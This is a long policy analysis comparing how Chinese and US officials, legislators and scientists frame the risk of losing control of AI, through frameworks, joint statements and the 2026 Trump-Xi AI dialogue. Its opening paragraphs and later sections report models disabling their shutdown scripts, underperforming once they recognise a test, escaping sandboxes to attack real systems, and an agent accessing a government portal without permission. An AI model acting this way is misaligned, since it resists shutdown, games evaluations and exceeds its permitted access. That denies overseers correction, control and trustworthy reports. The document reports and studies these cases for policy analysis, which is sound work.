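TC260 also describes dangerous behaviour in existing models, including taking system privileges and outside resources without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A box of examples describes some models that edited or disabled the script meant to shut them down and carried on working. Others deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, and some broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to "industry reports" and names no company, but the last one fits the attack on Hugging Face. The box is good evidence that Chinese officials follow such reports and take them seriously, but it doesn't independently confirm that models behave this way.

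Loss of control still takes up a small part of the document. The document classifies an escape from human control as a "derivative" risk, alongside AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. The section on all derivative risks takes up about two of the Chinese version's 48 pages, while an appendix on managing AI agents takes up nine. Wen also named agents as the main difference from earlier versions.

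Even the word 失控 ("loss of control") appears in both its senses. In the fifth general principle, it refers to agents that misbehave, in a paragraph that ends with a call for AI to always remain under human control. Later it describes a single robot in a group, for instance in an automated warehouse, that malfunctions and disrupts the others. Counting every use of the word as a warning about humanity's future would wrongly include the faulty robot.

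Officials who explained the new version to the public raised different concerns. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from state television, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre called for better tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies wanted to combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Neither mentioned an AI that escapes human control, perhaps because they were speaking to companies about what to do next. Still, the omission suggests that the preface is a poor guide to regulators' daily work.

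### "Operational loss of control"

In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The accompanying measures suggest a smaller concern than the rogue AI that the phrase brings to mind. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

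A developer who can block an agent and recover from its mistakes has not lost control in the extreme sense. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI in Chinese writing, so it started from the ordinary meaning and separated two ideas: a system may fail to run according to its rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. An agent that books the wrong flight is an example of the first, while an agent that nobody can switch off is an example of both. "Operational loss of control" most naturally covers the first, along with any case of the second that a company can still repair.

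But the two can be stages of one accident. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass their sandboxes (isolated test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened this way. The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got past a sandbox, one built by the British AI Security Institute. Rules for catching an agent early would help in such a case, whatever the officials had in mind when they wrote them.

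Version 3.0 of the framework describes the controls in more practical terms. According to OhmyNews, its appendix on agents calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and for a person to approve its high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The OhmyNews commentator compares this to how a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff. The approach is sensible for office software, but it assumes that an agent cannot hide copies of itself from the company retiring it.

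Reuters calls the May policy both "guidelines" and "rules", which leaves its legal force unclear. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would bind companies. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

### Xi Jinping and his ministers

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". He also asked the authorities to pay close attention to the intrinsic and derivative risks of AI, the two categories in TC260's framework. The words about human control echoed his 2023 governance initiative, and deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu had repeated them to the UN Security Council in September 2025. Xi has never publicly explained what would count as losing control. He could mean a superintelligence, an autonomous weapon or a chatbot that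 ignores its operator, so each of his officials can choose the meaning that suits their work.

A phrase from Xi still matters more than the same phrase from a professor, because officials can cite it when they ask for money or propose a rule. TC260 included almost the same words in version 3.0, two months after his speech. Given the phrase's history, the speech should not be credited with this, but officials are unlikely to remove the phrase now.

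Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Party's top leadership committee, said more at Davos in January 2025. He said that uncontrolled international competition over AI could become a "gray rhino", a term for a probable danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely call a particular risk a gray rhino, and that concrete action sometimes followed when they used the term about finance. Ding promised that China would not take part in "reckless" competition. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. That comparison is an argument for speed as well as for safety.

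China's leaders also included AI in their planning for emergencies. In February 2025 the Politburo held a study session on public security that covered AI alongside natural disasters, food and drug safety and cybersecurity. In the same week the government published a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI safety among the things to monitor, along with animal epidemics and trouble in the financial system. That September TC260 issued guidelines for emergencies caused by AI, with four levels of severity. Its example for the highest level was large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and its example for the second was a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The guidelines do not mention loss of control, but companies that follow them will have response teams, drills and a way to alert regulators, which would be useful in a worse emergency.

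Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out. He named six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). The Straits Times reports that he also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. In these passages, the danger comes from foreign AI that does what its owners want, or from AI that weakens the Party's hold on power. Zeng Yi fears something quite different, so quoting Chen simply as warning about "AI risk" would wrongly suggest that they share the same concern.

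### How a state think tank ranked the danger

In November 2025, CAICT, the research institute of China's industry ministry, published a report on AI safety that ranks the risks, which few official or semi-official texts in either country do. CAICT judged each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. It gave the highest priority to severe and likely dangers that already appear in existing systems. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but not very severe.

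CAICT rated the risk of self-awareness and loss of control in AGI "medium-low". It thought the harm would be very high but was unlikely in the near term, and that the technology was immature. It still asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This ranking is easy to defend as a guide to which problem to work on this year, but it is weaker as a measure of how much each danger matters. If a disaster were ten thousand times as bad as a data leak but only a thousandth as likely, its expected harm would still be ten times as great. Representative Don Beyer, quoted in the 2024 study, reasoned this way about extinction. He and CAICT could disagree about how much weight to give that risk even if they agreed on its probability.

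CAICT put much more effort into a more immediate danger, the misuse of coding models. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts. The researchers also noted that foreign AI tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values.

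Events then cast doubt on one of the ranking's assumptions. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (October 2026), Hu Naying, the deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, discussed that summer's incidents, in which models had left their test environments and entered real systems. In CAICT's own tests, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. These tests give Chinese officials first-hand evidence of the kind of behaviour for which TC260 had relied on industry reports.

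Hu wrote that the incidents do not show that AI in general is out of control, and certainly don't show that it is conscious. Some of the tests ran without the protections that ordinary users get. She saw a gap between what the models can do and the limits on them, and time to act before the risks spread. She wanted independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models, a system for reporting incidents, and human approval for actions that involve money, important data or production equipment. She did not revise CAICT's ranking, although by its own method the likelihood score should have risen after a year in which models became more autonomous and began to break out of sandboxes.

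In a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, experts warned more bluntly that fast-advancing AI could endanger "even human survival". Zeng Yi led the work with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and about 40 people contributed. They called for emergency procedures under the UN that could halt dangerous experiments. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mention AI and leave out its safety, as Concordia AI observes, so the experts were not speaking for the CAC.

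### What members of Congress say

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Much of the discussion, like the title, was about winning. The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and Thomas Mahnken. Mahnken suspected that China had no parallel conversation about the risks. By then, TC260's first framework, which has a passage on AI that competes with people for control, had been public for nine months.

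Some of the committee's members raised the risk of losing control of AI in any country, including their own. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, argued that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to align with human values and comply with the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI, including the United States, could leave the world facing an independent AGI. These remarks are much closer to what Hinton or Zeng fears than anything in Xi's speech is, but they were made by two members at a hearing and do not commit the House to anything.

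Some Republicans are also concerned. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely a loss of control is. A developer who released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of loss of control covers everything from a system that departs from its instructions to one that undermines the means of shutting it down. The Chinese term 失控 is about as broad, so translation is only part of the reason small failures are confused with extreme ones.

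Congress has also passed a modest measure on AGI. The annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar goes much further and would ban the development of superintelligence. OhmyNews summarises the discussion in Congress as being about audits of developers, "kill switches" and bans on superintelligence, which all concern how powerful a model is. That summary is fair for these bills, but it does not show how many members support them.

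### What the White House says

The executive branch has expressed much less worry in public. In February 2025, three weeks after Ding's speech in Davos, Vice President JD Vance told other governments at the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Its first sentence describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan directs the work of federal agencies but is not binding. Most of it is about removing regulations, building data centres and power stations, and selling American AI to allies.

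America's AI Action Plan devotes a few pages to dangerous models. It calls for the government to test frontier AI for its usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It assigns this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the administration dropped "safety" from the name. The plan also acknowledges that people understand the inner workings of frontier AI poorly, and it calls for research on interpreting and controlling it, mainly because the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Bengio might ask for the same research for a different reason, because he fears that such a system will resist its operators.

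Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. At the same meeting, China's Ma Zhaoxu called for AI to stay under human control at all times. The two were largely addressing different questions. Kratsios was objecting to who would govern AI, and someone could share his distrust of the UN and still be very worried about superintelligence.

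Trump himself seems less worried. On 14 September 2026 he compared concern about AI to the "global warming scam" and blamed it on "radical left democrats". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and concluded that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes these posts.

Two weeks later, on the same day as his order about the term "super intelligence", Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to deal with the risks, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

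The president had earlier called the fears a scam, but he now wanted audits. He may have been responding to the summer's incidents, to public opinion or to the companies themselves. The accord doesn't show which, because an auditor can look for leaked data or biased answers as easily as for a model that deceives its developers. The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Chinese companies signed under CAICT's alliance in December 2024. Those commitments included safety teams, tests by experts acting as attackers and some outside oversight, and CAICT asked the companies to report on their progress within three months.

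### Growth, security and content

Both governments put growth first, and TC260 says so almost as plainly as the White House. The principles of version 3.0 make innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and the prevention of risks the "starting point and end point" of the work. In the same paragraph, TC260 calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. It evidently sees no conflict between development and risk prevention, and neither did Ding in his remarks about brakes. American planners mention the trade-off more often, but usually to complain that rules slow companies down.

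National security is almost as prominent a concern, and each government treats the other as part of the problem. TC260 uses a very broad idea of safety, listing export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks of AI itself because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. American officials defend the same controls as a safety measure against China. The two governments agree more about weapons. The Action Plan warns of biological and chemical attacks, and the State Council's November 2025 white paper on arms control warns of growing risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses.

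The Chinese documents put far more emphasis on content. A commentator in OhmyNews notes that version 3.0 lists "cognitive warfare", "information cocoons" and illegal information that threatens the state's ideology among its risks. The commentator concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. This contrast is useful but too simple, because version 3.0 also includes the American fear, as the commentator acknowledges, and the White House also has views on content. In its Action Plan, it asks agencies to buy AI only from developers whose models are free of "ideological bias", and to test whether Chinese models repeat the Party's talking points. But Washington was using its power as a customer, while the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market.

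Extreme risks come after all three in the published priorities of both the US and Chinese executive branches. The only explicit rank is "medium-low", from CAICT, a think tank. Inferring an order from the other documents requires judgement, since a short passage at the end of a plan may still lead to a large, secret programme.

### Officials compared with officials

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says that Beijing sees AI as a "manageable risk, not an extinction event", while the American debate is about whether AI threatens humanity. Outlook India uses almost the same sentence, so it adds no evidence. The contrast is between Chinese policymakers and the scientists, company heads and former employees who have led the American debate.

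On 14 September, in the week when that summary appeared, Trump dismissed the warnings. The next day Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, called for safeguards to be strengthened soon to prevent AI "from getting out of control". These two statements are too little evidence to conclude that Beijing was worried and Washington was not. Guo was answering a question about American warnings and had every reason to make China look responsible, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise in November about human judgment was one that Xi could also have made.

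The first half of the summary is mostly right, because Chinese officials do write as if standards, tests and supervision can contain the danger. But the phrase "not an extinction event" is too strong. TC260 tells regulators to act promptly against risks to human survival and development, and the commentary on the CAC's website links loss of control to the same danger. These are short phrases in long documents, but the White House's Action Plan contains even less on this danger.

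In Congress, Tokuda, Hawley and Sanders have all publicly raised the possibility of losing control of AI, though they propose different remedies. China has no real counterpart to them because its legislators rarely contradict the leadership in public, which may make the official Chinese view look more united than it is. Brian Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Among officials, the sharper disagreement may be within Washington, where the president calls the danger a scam and a senator has proposed fining companies that don't test for it.

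## Joint statements, and two accounts of the same events

American and Chinese statements usually differ in audience and genre, which complicates comparison. These differences matter less when people from both countries sign the same text, because they have all accepted the same words. They also matter less when both governments respond to the same event within days of each other, as they did after the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and after the Trump-Xi meetings that September and November.

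Signatures still need careful interpretation, because people can agree to a statement without caring much about it, and drafters can attract more signatures by making the statement vaguer.

### What the signatories accepted

The table below covers the main texts on extreme risks that people or governments from both countries have signed. IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

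| Text | Claim about extreme risk | What the signatories want |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | A global effort to reduce it, as with pandemics and nuclear war |
| IDAIS, Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" | Coordinated regulation, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared study of the risks, with each country choosing its own policies |
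| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity | Emergency agreements between states, and research on verification |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that surpasses people could escape everyone's control, and no known method reliably prevents this | Proof of safety from developers, and red lines that others can verify |
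| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None in the statement itself; its introduction lists extinction among several concerns | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met |

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these joint statements that governments signed. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed it at a British summit, where Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. They agreed that catastrophic harm from the most capable models could be "either deliberate or unintentional", and they named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of risk. That phrase covers both a superintelligence with the wrong goals and a chatbot that ignores its instructions. The governments did not mention extinction or estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

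The two governments did not sign the same statements at the next two summits. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers wrote more specifically about models that might deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves without permission. China took part but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States refused. In 2024 each government supported the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, but those resolutions covered trustworthy systems and access for poorer countries, not people losing control of AI.

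The Bletchley Declaration is good evidence of what the US and Chinese governments could accept in 2023. But it was the Biden administration that endorsed it for the United States, so it is weak evidence of what Trump's administration would accept now.

The scientists at IDAIS went much further, and their statements became more specific over time. In Beijing, they wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also wanted to rule out systems that could autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

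Both limits were hard to apply by 2026, and even scientists who had agreed to them in Beijing could disagree about whether a company had crossed them. AI was doing part of Anthropic's research with only high-level human supervision. People had approved that work, so Anthropic may not have crossed the limit, but the scientists had not specified how much human "assistance" they required. OpenAI's agents clearly acted without permission when they broke into Hugging Face, but it is debatable whether the harm was serious enough to cross the other limit.

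The two shorter statements leave even more room for disagreement. Signatories of the extinction statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but they did not have to agree on how extinction might happen. One might fear an engineered virus, and another a machine that resists being switched off.

The superintelligence statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, has the opposite problem. Its signatories agree on a policy but not necessarily on the reason for it. They want building superintelligence to be prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The introduction mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction. The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who probably do not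 agree on why superintelligence is dangerous. A signature is therefore strong evidence that someone opposes a rush to superintelligence, but weaker evidence that they expect it to kill everyone.

### The same few people

Well-known Chinese and Western figures signed most of these texts together, but many of them are the same people each time, so the number of joint texts does not by itself show broad agreement between the two scientific communities. The next table shows some of the most prominent repeat signatories, along with two company heads who signed only once. A "yes" under IDAIS means the person has signed at least one of its statements.

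| Signatory | Workplace | Extinction statement | IDAIS | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yaqin | Tsinghua University | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
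| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montréal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Yes | No | No |

The Chinese rows contain eight signatures from only three people: Zhang, Zeng and Yao. Counting each IDAIS meeting separately would add signatures but no new people. Others have signed too, including Xue Lan, who leads the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, but these three are most of the Chinese signatories whom foreign readers recognise. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, the two scientists known to have briefed the Politburo on AI, are not among the regular signatories.

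The "American" signatories are just as unrepresentative of US AI leaders. Hinton and Bengio work in Canada, and Tegmark is president of the institute that organised the superintelligence statement. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement, which called only for making extinction risk from AI a priority. They did not sign the 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, something their companies were trying to build. This is consistent with Amodei's later position that AI development should slow down but not stop.

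Attendance at IDAIS is also by invitation, so its meetings, like the 2024 study, cannot show how common the concern is. They can show that the people who attend mean roughly the same thing. When Yao and Bengio warn separately about loss of control, a reader has to guess whether the Chinese and English terms match, but a joint statement in wording they both accept removes most of that doubt.

The superintelligence statement may also have been the more awkward one for the Chinese scientists to sign. Yao and Zhang were asking for a ban on something that Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, had just promised to build. Alibaba's chief executive had called superintelligence the ultimate goal of the technology a month earlier.

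### One essay, opposite accusations

Within three days of Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, Trump, two Chinese state newspapers and China's foreign ministry had responded to the warnings from American AI companies.

Trump said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president and called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China in the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he has dismissed such warnings as a "hoax".

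In an editorial on 14 September, the Chinese newspaper *China Daily* described the calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. Another Chinese newspaper, *Global Times*, had written a day earlier that the real aim was to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance.

In their accusations, Trump and Beijing each seem to have responded mainly to the part of Amodei's proposal that would hurt their own side. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down, which Trump could see as a gift to Beijing. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, which Beijing could see as the whole point of the plan.

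Trump, however, rejected the danger itself, while the Chinese editorials mostly attacked the executives' motives and asked who would write the rules. *China Daily* argued that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". That objection to China's exclusion would make little sense from someone who thought AI needed no safety framework. *Global Times* even claimed that excluding China from global innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The newspaper did not explain how, and it may have meant something less extreme than a machine that nobody can stop. Still, its editors evidently expected readers to see loss of control as something to avoid.

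China's foreign ministry changed its tone within a day. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. On 15 September he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control".

The difference between Guo's two answers may not mean much, because he was responding to journalists, and different questions can produce different emphases. Xi had used his formula about human control in July, so the second answer was closer to established policy than the first. Chinese officials could also hold both positions at once. On the day that Guo complained about fearmongering, the cybersecurity standards committee published the third version of its own warning about loss of control. The ministry was probably objecting to American executives giving the warning, not to the warning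 itself.

The timing may also have mattered, because Xi was due in Washington eight days after Guo's second answer and neither government had much to gain from a quarrel about AI just before a state visit. ChinaTechNews.com observes that the rhetoric softened after the first reactions and that the Chinese leadership in particular seemed keen to cooperate.

### One agreement in two texts

Trump and Xi had already agreed on a formal AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Misuse is probably the easiest extreme risk for the two governments to discuss, because neither has to admit that its own companies might lose control of their models.

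The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. The officials responsible for the AI dialogue were therefore also bargaining over tariffs. This may be convenient, but it exposes the dialogue to any breakdown in the trade talks.

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

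| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
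| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated a single text, and each government then inserted its own name for the technology. Xinhua's Chinese original uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in the dialogue's name, 中美人工智能对话. "SI" in American documents just means AI, so the dialogue has the same subject under both names. Neither government had announced a special negotiation about machines far more capable than people.

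In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), the foreign-policy scholar Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit in Beijing. She found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. At that time the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had settled on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The wording of these accounts can therefore converge through negotiation, but Liu's comparison suggests that the two governments may still mean different things by it.

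In September, the two governments jointly agreed only that AI has risks and benefits worth discussing, and that one of them might need to tell the other about an incident. Neither passage contains the word "safety", "control" or "catastrophic", although CBS News used "safety" in its headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The text describes the danger less strongly than the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 did. But if carried out, the agreement would create a direct line between Washington and Beijing, which the governments at Bletchley had not done.

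It is unclear what the line is for. The Axios reporter Ben Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had specified which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people had compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. ChinaTechNews.com mentions that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for American espionage. A quick explanation from Washington could then have prevented a dangerous response, but Washington would first have had to learn about the intrusion from OpenAI and be willing to admit it.

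The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua lists this after the eight main points and does not connect it with AI.

### Did Xi agree to the new name?

The two governments' accounts differ on terminology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a social media post in which Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name.

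The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter in depth and seek consensus. The ministry appears to have been polite about Trump's preference without adopting it. A government that had agreed to a term would not normally need to seek consensus on it, and the Chinese account published the same day still used the old term.

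The White House presented this as a joint decision, while China described it only as an American choice. The matter is small, but it is a useful check on American reports of what Xi has agreed to, because in this case Beijing's reply is available.

Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi described his position differently. At the White House on 24 September, he said that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI development always stays under human control. He also told Trump that they should guard together against the misuse of AI and draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, as Hindustan Times'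 *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* reports.

Trump could perhaps defend his claim, since Xi did not ask for a slowdown or propose new limits either. On that point at least, both presidents were content to let development continue. The Express Tribune's headline, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), similarly presents progress in AI as the purpose of the dialogue.

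After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports. He said that the country was ahead of China by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". This position leaves little room for the technical cooperation Xi had asked for, though one country can warn another about an incident without revealing how its models work.

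Readers can easily confuse who said what. For example, Mint published an automatically generated answer saying that both leaders agreed to keep AI development under human control. The agreed passages contain no such commitment, and in the public remarks it was Xi who used the phrase.

### Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to Xi's language in his speech of 10 November. He expected exchanges on testing models and on keeping human judgment in command, neither of which appears in what the governments had published in September. The Straits Times reports that he said in the same speech that the need for new kinds of risk management would grow as the technology advanced. Trump, by contrast, had told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

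Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips and servers, closing off a way for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents still met as planned on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

Xi said there that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) carries a similar Reuters summary of the official Chinese report. In November Xi made human control an aim of the two governments' coordination, which is slightly more concrete than the shared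 responsibility he had spoken of in September. He again did not indicate what losing control would mean.

Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches, which do differ in tone, but their statements did not directly answer each other. Xi asked for coordination between two countries, while Trump objected to global rules, and someone could consistently hold both positions. It is also unclear whether Xi's version of human control would require any regulation that Trump opposes.

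On the day of the meeting, RMF24's Polish report *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) noted that only Beijing had published an official account. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI, but attributes this to the Chinese account. Beijing was therefore reporting what Washington had promised, the reverse of the usual problem. The pledge is plausible, since Trump's Treasury secretary had promised to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, but an American text would be firmer evidence of it.

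The presidents also held talks with Vladimir Putin that day. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) summarises the results as agreements on energy and nuclear risks.

Both governments had promised another exchange in the AI dialogue by the end of November. The Korea Times had suggested this probably meant the Trump-Xi meeting itself. If so, the exchange may have been a few minutes between two presidents whose long agenda included tariffs and Taiwan. In its account of the meeting, Global Times does not mention a separate session of experts or report whether the channel for incidents was working.

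### The military pledge

One American official, Bessent, is the source for the most specific commitment attributed to both leaders. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him at some length.

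He described the agreement in more than one way. First he said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Then he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These would be very different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones that each choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the last version, because a human launched it, but it would break the first, because nobody was involved in the drones' decisions about whom to kill. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved" either. A person who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in some sense, but may do little more than press a button.

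The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, as Global Times reports it, does not include a military pledge. The table below separates the claims that both governments have published from those that come from only one side.

| Claim | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| There will be an AI dialogue on risks and benefits | White House text, September | Government text, September |
| There will be a channel for AI incidents | White House text, September | Government text, September |
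| Both leaders will say "super intelligence" | White House text, September | Ministry only "respects" the American wording |
| The two sides will exchange methods for testing models | Bessent's expectation, 10 November | Not in the September text |
| The two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control | Bessent expects exchanges on "human judgment" | Xi, 19 November |
| People must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent on television, 20 November | Not in Global Times' account of the meeting |

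Bessent's account of the agreement may be accurate even though China has not mentioned it. Governments leave things out of their accounts of meetings, and Beijing may have preferred to put trade and Taiwan first. Or Xi may have repeated his general formula and Bessent took it to cover weapons, which would be a reasonable reading. But the episode with the name "super intelligence" is a reason to wait for Beijing's version. Bessent also had some interest in announcing a success. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip and gave no specifics about the trade discussions.

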